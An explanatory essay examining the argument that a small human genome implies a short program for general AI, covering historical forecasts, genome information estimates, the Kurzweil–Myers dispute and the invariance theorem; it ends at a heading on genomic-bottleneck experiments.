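# How many conceptual breakthroughs strong AI still needs, and what brains and DNA show about it

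## What does the argument from brains and DNA claim?

John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, defined it in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". Strong AI, the field's most ambitious goal, is a system that matches humans across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Most writers now call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" to mean a machine that has a mind, but whether a system has a mind is a separate question from what it can do.

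Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about how far off strong AI is, and much of the disagreement is about ideas rather than hardware. A breakthrough is a new idea that lets AI systems do something that more computing power and data alone would not have made possible. Some people argue that few breakthroughs remain, because the human brain already does what strong AI would have to do, and the DNA instructions for growing a brain take up less storage space than a feature film. Others think several ideas as important as deep learning are still missing.

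The argument uses units from computing. A bit is a single choice between two values, 0 and 1. Eight bits make a byte, enough to store one typed character. A megabyte is a million bytes, and a gigabyte is a billion. Deep learning, the method behind most of today's AI systems, uses neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A network's parameters are the numbers it multiplies by in those layers. During training, a computer sets the parameters automatically by running the network on many examples and adjusting them a little each time to improve the outputs.

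People may therefore write only a few thousand lines of code for an AI system of this kind, while training can set hundreds of billions of parameters. In the argument from brains and DNA, the genome corresponds to the code and the adult brain to the trained network.

### The argument in five steps

1. Brains are physical systems, and human brains have general intelligence.
2. The instructions for growing a human brain fit in the genome, the complete set of DNA that a person inherits.
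3. A program for general intelligence can therefore be small.
4. A small program contains few ideas, and researchers have already found some of them, so few ideas remain.
5. Strong AI is therefore near, once computers are powerful enough to run the program.

The first step is an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by pointing to an example. The genome argument proper is the inference from a small genome to a small program. The last two steps are about how much researchers still have to discover and how quickly they will discover it.

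Each step of the argument could be false even if the earlier ones are true. Brains could be physical systems with general intelligence even if the genome held only part of what is needed to make a brain, with the rest coming from the egg cell, the body and years of upbringing. The genome could hold all the instructions and the computer program could still be large, because living cells carry out those instructions and a programmer might have to write down what the cells do. A small program might exist but contain ideas that are very hard to find. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing gave an example of a small program that was hard to work out. He had written it for the Manchester computer using only 1,000 units of storage. It answered any sixteen-figure number with another one, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the next. Even if only a few ideas remain to be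 found, each could take decades.

Small doubts about each step in such a chain add up quickly. If each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance of being right, given that the steps before it are right, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Strong AI could still arrive by another route if a step is wrong, so the remaining 67 percent is not the chance that it is far away. Researchers might, for example, train an enormous system on enormous amounts of data and never find the compact program.

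### Turing's sum

Turing's 1950 estimate of the program's size was for a machine that could play the imitation game well. In this game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity at the time ranged from 10¹⁰ (10 billion) to 10¹⁵ bits, and Turing leaned towards the low end. He also guessed that most of this capacity stored visual impressions and only a very small fraction was used for higher kinds of thinking. He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes) to play the game well, at least against a blind opponent. That is half of what he reckoned the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* held.

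Speed did not worry him, since parts of the machines of his day already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The problem was mainly one of programming, and he priced it from his own output of about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working for fifty years, with no days off, would produce

60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits,

which covers the whole requirement, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". (At 250 working days a year the same team would get three quarters of the way.) The sum prices the typing. It has no entry for working out what to type, and in research that is where most of the wastepaper comes from.

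Turing wanted a faster method, and he suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain contained so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program. In his comparison with evolution, the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the machine correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment takes the place of natural selection. He outlined the genome argument in this way three years before James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA, though he did not estimate the genome's size in bytes. He expected the experimenter to be quicker than evolution, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. He did not expect to find a good child machine on the first attempt, and he admitted that he had no very convincing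 positive arguments for his views.

Turing proposed to test his claim at the end of the century. By then an ordinary personal computer had roughly 10⁹ bits of working memory, but no program played the imitation game well. Either his storage figure was too low or something else was missing. Later evidence suggests both. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up nearly 3,000 times Turing's figure, and the model also depends on methods that nobody had in 1950.

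Another early version of the argument used evolutionary time to estimate how hard AI would be to build. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, a history of AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy). Good concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby would then cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more than a baby. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978. In 1970 he moved the date for a machine that far surpasses any human to about 1994, give or take ten years. Good may well have been right that most of the work lies in what humans share with other animals. But his dates also assumed that the lizard would be quick to build, and the evolutionary timetable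 gave no reason to think so.

### Carmack's version

The programmer John Carmack, co-creator of the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, gave the fullest modern statement of the argument in early 2023, in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*. He had just left Meta to work full time on strong AI at his own company, Keen Technologies. He said that a person's entire DNA comes to less than a gigabyte, and that the brain's share is "like 40 megabytes" and not tightly coded. He concluded that the code for strong AI will be a few tens of thousands of lines, which one person could write. By his figures, the Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million lines, while the core code of GPT-3, or of the protein-structure system AlphaFold, has only thousands.

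Carmack cited the usual figures for the grown brain, about 86 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion connections between them. Storing one bit per connection would take 12,500 gigabytes, so a genome of less than one gigabyte cannot list the connections one by one. It can only hold rules for how a brain grows and learns. Carmack sees the same pattern in today's AI, "a simple program exploited at massive scale".

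At forty characters per line, though, his 40 megabytes of code would be a million lines, about twenty times as many as he expects. The genome might encode information loosely enough to explain the difference, but the shortness of existing AI programs supports his estimate better than DNA does.

Carmack bases his count of missing ideas on a decade of deep learning, not on the 40 megabytes. He saw a handful of relatively simple techniques in that decade, and said it "feels like" half a dozen more insights would be enough. In an earlier interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *John Carmack*, he bet on fewer than six, each short enough to write on the back of an envelope, and thought it likely that forerunners of all of them are already in the research literature. His estimate deserves some weight as an experienced programmer's judgment about what kind of idea has worked so far.

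Carmack put the chance of "clear signs of life" in 2030 at about 60 percent, up from the 50 percent he had given three or four years before, and the chance by 2050 at 95 percent. By signs of life he meant a being running on computers that most people would recognise as intelligent and conscious. He compared it to a toddler, unable to multiply but able to learn from the people around it, which engineers and developmental psychologists could then study and teach. The 60 percent is therefore a forecast for the start of that education, and strong AI would come at the end of it. He expected sufficient hardware to be reasonably common within a decade. But he said strong AI was "not a simple matter of engineering", because nobody knew how to do it, whereas with games, rockets and virtual reality he had seen clearly how to reach the goal.

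Keen looked for the missing ideas with a very small team. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does well), joined the company, and Carmack complained in an announcement by Amii, a research institute in Alberta, of "fashions that may yet hinder important breakthroughs". In slides for a later Keen Technologies talk, when the company had six researchers, Carmack listed his own missteps, including starting at too low a level and avoiding larger experiments for too long. He had ruled out large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they "can know everything without learning anything". By 2025 he was working with a robot that plays a real Atari console through a camera and a mechanical joystick, according to Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025). Sutton has since left to start his own laboratory (Constantin, *Richard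 Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, 2026). Sutton wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Six people are too few to test whether the whole field could find the remaining ideas, but nothing in Keen's experience suggests that short ideas are quick to find.

### McCarthy's price and the case for missing ideas

McCarthy shared Turing's confidence that machines could one day do anything intellectual that people can. Muehlhauser found his best-known remark on the subject in a 1977 article, in which McCarthy said that progress would require "conceptual breakthroughs" and that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. He thought that it would take five to 500 years. BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* adds two Maxwells and five Faradays to the quotation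 and dates it to 1978, but gives no source, so the 1977 wording is safer to use.

The order matters in the joke. Money could produce results in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, because its physicists already understood the principles. McCarthy thought that AI had not reached that stage. By the end of 1972 he was giving the same range of five to 500 years, and he explained its width by saying that researchers had not yet fully identified the main problems. He thought that AI needed at least one major stroke of genius, and that human-level AI might follow within a few years or might first require many more discoveries. Johnson (1984), in *The State of the Art*, found him still weighing both possibilities. McCarthy told him that perhaps "all we lack is one Einstein", but that AI was more probably a difficult science like genetics, which took about a century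 to get from Gregor Mendel's peas to the double helix.

In slides for a later talk, McCarthy asked whether computers a thousand times faster, or bigger neural networks, would be enough, and answered, "Most likely we need fundamental new ideas." Bigger neural networks have since achieved far more than that answer would suggest, so it deserves less trust now than when he gave it. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put himself at "70 to 80% there" in 2026 and expected AGI within a couple of years. The same article quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who objects that the scaling laws behind such confidence are observed regularities, not properties of the universe. Scaling here means improving AI systems with more computing power, data and parameters while leaving the methods largely unchanged.

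In the strongest form of their argument, people who think big ideas are missing accept that brains work, that the genome is small, and that a short program for general intelligence probably exists. They reply that a short program can still be hard to find. Today's systems still lack abilities that every child has, such as retaining what they learn from new experience while in use. If scaling doesn't provide these abilities, someone has to discover how to. If each one requires an idea as important as deep learning, strong AI has to wait for several discoveries of a kind that is rare and can't be scheduled, however much money is spent.

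Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped start the deep-learning boom, holds a similar view. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he predicted that scaling up a further hundredfold would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do, and that the field would enter another age of research from 2026.

Carmack is closer to this camp than his 40 megabytes suggest. He also thinks ideas are missing, and half a dozen is not obviously fewer than "several". He differs on how large each idea is, and therefore on how long he expects to wait for it. He pictures ideas that each fit on the back of an envelope. But the central rule of deep learning is that short too (change each parameter in the direction that reduces the error), and researchers had it for decades before it produced good results.

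## How much information does the human genome hold, and how much of it builds the brain?

DNA is a double chain of four chemical units, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. A always faces T on the opposite strand, and C always faces G, so each matched pair (a base pair) carries only one letter's worth of information. Picking one letter out of four takes two bits. A could be 00, C 01, G 10 and T 11, and four letters then fit in a byte. One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, so its size is

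3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 ÷ 8 ≈ 775 million bytes,

or 775 megabytes. Published totals run from about 2.85 to 3.3 billion letters, which would give 710 to 825 megabytes.

Most human cells carry two copies, one from each parent, which together come to 1.55 gigabytes. One copy saved as an ordinary text file, with one byte for each letter, takes up 3.1 gigabytes. People sometimes quote 4 gigabytes, which is more than any of these figures. Much larger numbers also circulate because sequencing machines read each stretch of DNA many times. According to Stanford Engineering's *making personalized medicine practical*, the raw data behind a single genome can fill many terabytes, or thousands of gigabytes.

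The best figure for the genome's size in this argument is 775 megabytes. It counts two bits per DNA base, rather than the eight a text file uses, and only one of the genome's two copies, since they are nearly identical. The argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because even a 4-gigabyte genome would be about 3,000 times too small to list the brain's connections one by one.

### Compressing the whole genome

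Lossless compression shrinks a file so that a computer can restore it exactly. It works by exploiting repetition, which is common in the genome. Kellis, Wold and colleagues (2014) estimated in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* that recognisable repeats make up nearly half of all letters. Many are the remains of sequences that copied themselves around the genome over evolutionary time. One of the most common, Alu, is about 300 letters long. In the self-published paper *Information content of human intelligence and life* (2006), the mathematician Warren Smith counted more than a million copies of Alu, which make up about 11 percent of human DNA.

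A million copies of Alu, at 300 letters each, take up 75 megabytes. If the copies were identical, a compressor could store Alu once and list its locations in about 4 megabytes. But the copies have picked up different mutations. If a typical copy differs from the original at one letter in ten, recording which letters changed, and to what, takes about 190 bits, compared with 600 for writing the copy out in full. For all million copies, the differences alone take up about 24 megabytes.

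General-purpose compressors such as gzip look mainly for exact repeats that lie close together, and they compress DNA little or no better than simply storing each letter in two bits. Programs designed for DNA typically use 1.6 to 1.9 bits per letter, which still comes to 620 to 740 megabytes for one copy of the genome.

A team led by Stanford engineers compressed a complete human genome to 2.5 megabytes. They used reference-based compression, which stores only the differences between one person's DNA and a standard human genome. Reconstructing the person's genome therefore requires the standard genome as well. The 2.5 megabytes measure how much one person differs from the standard genome, and that figure is very little help in estimating how much information it takes to make a human being.

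Lossless compression also keeps every letter, including those that do nothing. A random stretch of useless DNA is the hardest kind to compress. Estimating the size of the instructions more closely requires working out which letters matter and discarding the rest.

### Finding the letters that matter

Biologists can test whether DNA is useful by comparing species. Mutations occur in useful and useless DNA alike, but animals whose useful DNA is damaged tend to leave fewer descendants, so the damage tends to disappear from the population. This process is called purifying selection. Over millions of years, it leaves useful sequences more alike between species than chance would explain, and biologists call such sequences "constrained".

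Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, compared mammal genomes in pairs to look for DNA that natural selection has protected from change. They recorded where one species had gained or lost letters relative to the other, and measured the distances between neighbouring changes. In useless DNA, these distances follow a predictable distribution. Real genomes have more long stretches without gains or losses than they would if all their DNA were useless, and the size of the excess shows how much DNA selection has protected.

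The answer depends heavily on which species are compared. Humans share about 111 million constrained letters with horses, but only about 69 million with mice, whose DNA has diverged further. Rands and colleagues concluded that sequences that code for proteins are very stable, but that evolution has gained or lost about half of today's constrained non-coding sequence in the last 130 million years or so. A comparison with mice misses any sequence that became useful only in the human lineage. They therefore fitted a model of this turnover and extrapolated it to the present day. They estimated that 8.2 percent of the human genome is constrained, with a range of 7.1 to 9.2 percent, or 220 to 286 million letters. At two bits each, that is 55 to 72 megabytes. The extrapolation assumes that the total amount of useful sequence stays constant over time, which they acknowledged they could not formally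 justify.

The Zoonomia project later compared the genomes of 240 mammal species letter by letter. Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, estimated that at least 332 million letters are constrained, which is about 10.7 percent of the genome, or 83 megabytes. They could confidently identify only 101 million of these individually, or 25 megabytes. The larger figure comes from comparing the overall distribution of scores with the distribution expected without selection, which shows how many letters are constrained but not which ones. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, gives the same 332 million letters as 11.6 percent because he divides by 2.85 billion.

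Two bits per letter is also a slight overestimate. Some letters in a useful stretch can change without doing harm, because several combinations of letters often code for the same amino acid. Christmas and colleagues found constraint at 74 percent of the coding positions where every change alters the protein, but at only 18.5 percent of those where no change does. A program that reproduced only what matters could leave some of these letters unspecified.

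### ENCODE's 80 percent

ENCODE, a large project to map the working parts of human DNA, produced a very different number. *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) combined 1,640 datasets from 147 cell types and assigned biochemical functions to 80 percent of the genome, which would be about 620 megabytes. The project counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it encoded a defined product or showed a reproducible biochemical signature, such as protein binding, in even one cell type.

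Much of the total comes from transcription, in which a cell copies DNA into the related molecule RNA. The consortium found 62 percent of the genome in long RNA molecules or known gene segments, but the regions where it found DNA-binding proteins covered only 8.1 percent. Cells transcribe a gene together with long stretches that they then cut out, so transcription alone is weak evidence that every letter has a function. The parts of genes that code for proteins make up 1.22 percent of the genome, or about 9 megabytes.

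Critics objected to ENCODE's definition of function more than to its measurements. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* argues that treating every activity as a function is like saying that a car's bonnet has the function of harming pedestrians. In a review two years later, Kellis and other ENCODE scientists accepted that biochemical signals are not definitive proof of function. They gave the example of GATA1, a protein that switches on important genes in developing red blood cells but also attaches to many other sites where nobody has detected any effect. Zoonomia's data support the same conclusion. Ponting notes that 88 percent of the 15.6 million protein-binding sites the project examined showed no conservation between species.

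Genome size gives another reason to doubt that most human DNA is useful. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* reports that the lungfish genome is 60 times larger than the human one, and a lungfish probably doesn't need 60 times as many instructions. A species can also maintain only a limited amount of useful DNA, because every child is born with new mutations, and the more of the genome matters, the more of them do harm. Kellis and colleagues cite an early calculation that put the maximum at about 20 percent of the genome, but they note that estimates of the human mutation rate are still uncertain.

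The functional share of the genome could be larger than these estimates. Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, argued that measurements of constraint are circular because they assume that old repeats are useless and then use them as the baseline. The Zoonomia team did use this baseline, so its estimate is too low if some of those repeats are useful. The objection has less force against Rands and colleagues, who measured constraint by the excess of long unbroken stretches. They used old repeats to estimate how far two species had diverged, and got similar results with a different kind of neutral site. Constraint also misses sequences that became useful very recently, and Kellis and colleagues cite several corrected estimates of 12 to 15 percent.

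*A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* combines 22 measures of conservation and biochemical activity to calculate the probability that each position is functional. That probability is above 50 percent for 33.3 percent of the genome, which would be about 260 megabytes. But the model assumes that the measures are independent of one another among functional positions and among nonfunctional ones. Biochemical signals overlap a great deal, so the model may count the same evidence several times.

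Constraint is the better measure of a program's size because it indicates how many letters someone would have to get right. A letter that can change freely for millions of years without harming its owner is probably not one of them. The estimates of Rands and colleagues and Zoonomia's minimum fall between 55 and 83 megabytes, and 15 percent of the genome would be about 116. Even if ENCODE's figure were correct, the instructions would take up less than the whole genome's 775 megabytes.

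### The brain's share

Nobody has measured how much of the useful DNA builds the brain, and the answer depends on what counts as building it. ENCODE's catalogue lists about 20,700 human protein-coding genes. Surveys of gene activity generally find that around four fifths of such genes are active somewhere in the brain. Only roughly 10 to 15 percent are markedly more active there than in other organs.

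If the rest of the useful DNA divides in the same proportions as the genes, the brain's share is somewhere between 6 and 66 megabytes, a range that includes Carmack's 40. The high figure is four fifths of Zoonomia's 83 megabytes, and the low figure is 10 percent of the 63 megabytes in Rands and colleagues' central estimate. The elevenfold difference comes mostly from the choice of what to count as part of the brain's share.

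Neither choice is obviously right. Most genes active in the brain do routine work that every cell needs, such as releasing energy from sugar or making proteins. An engineer who already has a computer might leave them out. But some shared genes also have functions specific to brain cells, and a gene can help build the brain in the embryo and then become inactive in the adult. Some genes active elsewhere in the body also affect the brain. For example, a baby whose thyroid gland, in the neck, makes too little hormone can suffer lasting intellectual disability without treatment.

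Biologists also don't know what much of the useful DNA does. Christmas and colleagues found that about 80 percent of the constrained letters they could identify lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes, and half of all the letters they identified had no functional label in ENCODE's resource. None of the six cell types that ENCODE studied most closely in 2012 was a brain cell. Ponting expects that experiments have especially neglected DNA that works in rare cell types or in early development, and both matter a great deal for growing a brain. Some of the unlabelled letters probably help build the brain, but nobody knows how many.

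| What the figure covers | Millions of letters | Megabytes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the genome | 3,100 | 775 | Counted |
| One copy, losslessly compressed | 3,100 | 620–740 | Typical results of DNA compressors |
| Biochemically active DNA (ENCODE) | about 2,490 | about 620 | Activity measured, function assumed |
| Constrained DNA (Christmas and colleagues) | at least 332 | at least 83 | Estimated from 240 species |
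| Constrained DNA (Rands and colleagues) | 220–286 | 55–72 | Extrapolated from pairs of species |
| Constrained letters identified one by one (Christmas and colleagues) | 101 | 25 | Measured, with a 5 percent false discovery rate |
| Protein-coding sequence (ENCODE) | about 38 | about 9 | Counted from a catalogue of genes |
| The brain's share | 25–265 | 6–66 | Depends on an assumed boundary |

### Kurzweil's two figures

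The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has published the best-known guesses. In *One Half an Argument*, published on Edge in 2001, he wrote that the genome holds only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. He said that removing redundancies, such as the repeated Alu sequence, reduced the genome's 800 million bytes to this figure, but he did not show the calculation.

Removing repeats cannot shrink the genome to 23 megabytes. Deleting every recognisable repeat would cut it roughly in half, to about 390 megabytes, and the rest would still have to shrink seventeenfold. Lossless compression would also have to keep the differences between Alu copies, which by the rough estimate above would fill 23 megabytes on their own. The figure looks more plausible as an estimate of useful DNA, because it equals 3 percent of the genome and is close to the 25 megabytes that Zoonomia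 researchers could identify letter by letter. But it is well below their minimum for all constrained DNA.

By 2010 Kurzweil's figure was 50 million bytes, which he again attributed to removing redundancies and lossless compression. He assigned about half of it to the brain, a share that no measurement supports. In other talks he gave ranges such as 30 to 100 million bytes, and said that the compressed total included the so-called junk. Fitting all 3.1 billion letters into 50 million bytes would leave 0.13 bits for each, and the best DNA compressors need more than ten times that. His figure is therefore an assumption about how much of the genome matters. It falls just below Rands and colleagues' range, so he may have been roughly right about the useful total.

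Smith estimated far less, 6 or 81 kilobytes (thousands of bytes), depending on the model. He reasoned that all the information in DNA has to pass through the cell's network of interacting proteins and other chemicals, which takes only 2.4 or 32 million bits to describe. He then estimated that 2 percent of this description accounts for what makes humans intelligent and other animals not. Even if the 2 percent were correct, it would measure the difference between a human and another animal, much as the Stanford team's 2.5 megabytes measured the difference between one person and a reference genome. A programmer would still need the information that humans share with other animals.

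## Does a small genome show that the program for intelligence is small?

The genome argument compares DNA, which a living cell reads, with code, which a computer reads. Something that takes a few letters of DNA might therefore take pages of code. A theorem in computer science about translating between languages shows where this step of the argument is weakest.

### Description length

The description length of an object is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it, in a stated programming language. It is also called Kolmogorov complexity, after Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the mathematicians who developed the idea in the 1960s. The letters "ab" repeated sixteen times take 32 characters, but the instruction "write ab 16 times" takes only 17. A typical random string of 32 characters has no description much shorter than itself. No program can calculate the description length of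 every object, but upper limits are easy to find, because any program that produces an object is at least as long as the shortest one. In the genome argument, the genome serves as one such program, since it certainly produces a brain.

Description length depends on the language, but only up to a point. Take two programming languages, U and V, and write K_U(x) for the description length of an object x in U. By the invariance theorem, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

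K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The proof uses an interpreter, which is a program in U that reads and runs any program in V. Attaching the shortest V program for x to the interpreter gives a U program that produces x, and its length is K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The constant c is therefore the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x.

In the genome argument, x is a newborn's brain, V is DNA as interpreted by a fertilised egg in a womb, and U is a language such as Python. The theorem limits the brain's description length in Python to 775 megabytes plus c, the length of an interpreter that computes everything cells, bodies and chemistry do with a genome. Mathematicians can often ignore c because it stays constant as the objects they study get longer, but the human genome has a fixed size. If the interpreter took 10 gigabytes, the limit would be about 10.8 gigabytes, and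 the small size of the genome would hardly matter.

A description can be short because most of the information is in the interpreter. For example, someone could design a language in which the single bit 1 prints the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The encyclopaedia's description length in that language would be one bit, but the interpreter would have to contain all of its text.

The choice of x also matters, because strong AI doesn't require reproducing a particular baby's brain, connection by connection. Any program with the same abilities would do. A program that simulates a working brain would qualify, so any upper limit on its length also applies to the shortest program for strong AI, which could be much shorter.

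### The Kurzweil–Myers dispute

Kurzweil and the biologist PZ Myers argued about this step in August 2010. In a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Kurzweil had converted the 25 million bytes he assigned to the brain into a million lines of code. According to a press report, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a human brain.

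Myers replied in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the genome contains a collection of molecular tools, along with regulatory DNA that makes cells respond to their surroundings, but not the brain's design. The brain takes shape as billions of cells interact, and a programmer who started from the genome would have to simulate all those interactions. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," Myers wrote. He considered the development of the organism to be the program.

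Myers gave the example of RHEB, a protein in the brain made of only 184 amino acids. Biologists learned what RHEB does by altering one protein at a time and measuring the effect on others. They could not have worked it out from the sequence.

He also unfairly accused Kurzweil of reducing RHEB to about 12 bytes. The protein has 184 amino acids, each encoded by three DNA letters of two bits, so the coding sequence needs 184 × 3 × 2 = 1,104 bits, or 138 bytes. Kurzweil attributed his sixteenfold reduction mainly to repeats in the genome as a whole, and he did not claim that every gene would shrink by the same factor. But the example does show that c has to include the chemistry that folds the chain and brings it into contact with its partners, because without that chemistry the 138 bytes would not be enough to make a working protein.

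Kurzweil replied that he had predicted reverse-engineering the brain would take two decades, not one, and that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome. He expected researchers to study the brain itself. He cited the genome as one of several reasons to think that the brain's design is simpler than trillions of lines of code, and "not a proposed strategy for accomplishing reverse-engineering". His narrower claim was that the genome limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. This answers much of Myers's attack, because the genome can limit the size of the brain's design even if nobody knows how to read that design from the genome.

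Myers (2010) also rejected the limit in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. He argued that a seed of information can start a process in which later interactions keep adding information, so the size of the seed does not limit the complexity of the result. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel chip and concludes that operating systems and computer games must be small. He added that a perfect emulator of the chip would not include the game *Halo: Reach*.

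Myers is only partly right about this. A fixed set of rules applied to some input cannot produce an output with a greater description length than the rules and the input together. Interactions between cells can produce enormous variety, but if they follow fixed chemical rules, they add no description length. Any extra information has to come from the rules, the surroundings or chance. The chip does not contain *Halo: Reach*, because programmers wrote the game separately and somebody loaded it. The comparison therefore works for what a person learns after birth, but it works for the growth of an embryo only if the surroundings supply a comparable amount of information.

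The neurologist Steven Novella assessed the exchange in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He thought Myers was too harsh but agreed more with him than with Kurzweil. His main objection was that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual input to develop properly, binocular vision needs two working eyes, and the language areas need exposure to language. He thought Kurzweil had underestimated how much information this interaction adds.

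Kurzweil also pointed to repetition in the brain. He counted about ten billion copies of one module in the cerebellum, a region involved in skilled movement, and about a billion copies of a more complex one in the cortex. Myers and Novella both accepted that the brain repeats similar elements but denied that the copies are identical. Myers noted that each pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, is unique. Novella added that each copy has its own meaningful pattern of connections to other regions. Repetition alone therefore can't establish how simple the brain is, but it does make a short description more plausible, because the differences between copies may come from learning and chance.

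### Where the rest of the information could come from

An egg contains machinery for reading DNA, and a genome is useless without it. But the genome also contains the instructions for most of this machinery, including the proteins that copy DNA and help build other proteins. Adding a full description of the cell to the genome would therefore count most of the machinery twice. The DNA leaves out the initial state of the egg, such as which molecules it contains and roughly where they are. Nobody has measured how much of this information building a brain requires.

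A computer would also have to calculate what the molecules do. The basic equations that govern atoms in a cell fit on about a page, so a program that solved them for a whole embryo could be short, but no foreseeable computer could finish running it. A faster program would need shortcuts for how proteins fold, how cells move and how signals spread, and those shortcuts might take up far more space than the genome. Myers noted in 2010 that biologists could not yet predict a protein's shape from its sequence. AlphaFold can now do this for many proteins, but it was trained on a large collection of known structures.

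Description length ignores running time, so c may be fairly small in the strict mathematical sense, but it could be enormous for a programmer who needs a brain simulation to finish. Myers's objection is strong against growing a brain in software from its DNA, but Kurzweil did not propose that.

A more radical but very weak objection is that the laws of physics might contain part of the brain's design. The fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force, has endless decimal places, and its first 30 billion digits could hold about 100 gigabits, or 16 times the information in one copy of the genome. Even distant digits could matter, because small changes in a chaotic system can have large effects later. But this shows only that changing a distant digit might lead to a different brain, not that the brain would fail to work. Neurons function despite the constant random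 motion of their molecules, so they can hardly depend on the billionth digit of a physical constant. The constants have also stayed the same, as far as anyone can tell, while changes in genomes produced the brains of mice, octopuses and humans.

Novella is right that a brain needs input from its environment to develop normally, but most of that input doesn't have to be very specific. Children who are born blind can grow up with full general intelligence, and so can deaf children who learn a sign language early. Billions of people have grown up in very different places and with different languages. A developer can supply a large amount of varied data without designing it, so the need for input increases the amount of data strong AI needs but has little effect on the length of its program.

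Some differences between neurons come from random events during growth. Listing them for one brain would take a lot of space, but if any similar set of random differences works equally well, a programmer can replace the list with a few lines of code that generate random numbers.

The blog post *Complexity of Intelligence* (2010) argues that a programmer may not need to translate DNA. If one in every 2ⁿ programs in a language is intelligent, it takes about n bits to pick one out, so a genome of modest size suggests that intelligent programs are not extremely rare among those DNA can express. The post concludes that they should be about as common in computer code, unless DNA is especially good at producing intelligence. DNA is very good at specifying proteins and objects that copy themselves, because its survival depends on both. But intelligence is not a by-product of how cells work, and most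 living things survive without it.

The post's argument makes a compact program likely but doesn't come close to proving it, so the post goes too far in calling its conclusion overwhelmingly probable. It assumes that the two languages are roughly equal at this task until someone shows otherwise, but nobody has sampled programs in either language to check. Evolution also had hundreds of millions of years to build up cell types and growth signals that make it easier for small changes in DNA to produce useful changes in a brain. Most of that machinery is encoded in the DNA, however, so it already counts towards the genome's size. Only the part that chemistry supplies without any encoding could make the comparison misleading, and computers have built-in advantages of their own, such as exact arithmetic and perfect copying.

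### Why the genome cannot list the brain's wiring

Even one bit per connection is far too much for the genome, and a usable list would also have to name the neuron at the far end of each connection. Picking out one neuron from 86 billion takes about 36 bits. For 100 trillion connections, the list would take

10¹⁴ × 36 ÷ 8 = 4.5 × 10¹⁴ bytes,

or 450 terabytes. That is roughly 600,000 times the size of one copy of the genome. The list would not even include the strength of each connection.

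The neuroscientist Zador (2019) made a similar calculation in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, using 100 billion neurons and 37 bits per connection. He described the genome as at least a million times too small, but his figures give about 600,000 times.

Most connections are short, so a more compact list could include only nearby neurons as possible targets. If every neuron connected only to cells among its nearest million, each connection would take 20 bits and the list would shrink to 250 terabytes, which is still over 300,000 times too large for the genome.

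The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. A grid showing which neurons connect to which would take 302², or about 91,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, enough for more than 2,000 such grids, and the wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next. A genome can therefore specify a small nervous system connection by connection, but the human genome has to use rules instead.

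A short rule can specify a very large network. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Growing nerve fibres can find their targets by the molecules on the surface of other cells, so one rule can apply to millions of neurons of the same type. Other rules strengthen or weaken connections according to how the animal uses them. Kurzweil described the genome similarly on Edge, as a set of processes that start with a good deal of randomness and then organise themselves.

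The wiring calculation gives the genome argument limited support. It shows that most of the detail in an adult brain comes from repeated rules, chance and experience, but it doesn't show whether those rules would be short in a computer language or whether anyone can find them.

### Experiments with a genomic bottleneck

Zador calls the mismatch between a small genome and a large brain the "genomic bottleneck". He suggests that the bottleneck might be useful as well as unavoidable, because a genome that cannot store every detail has to store general patterns, which may work in more situations.

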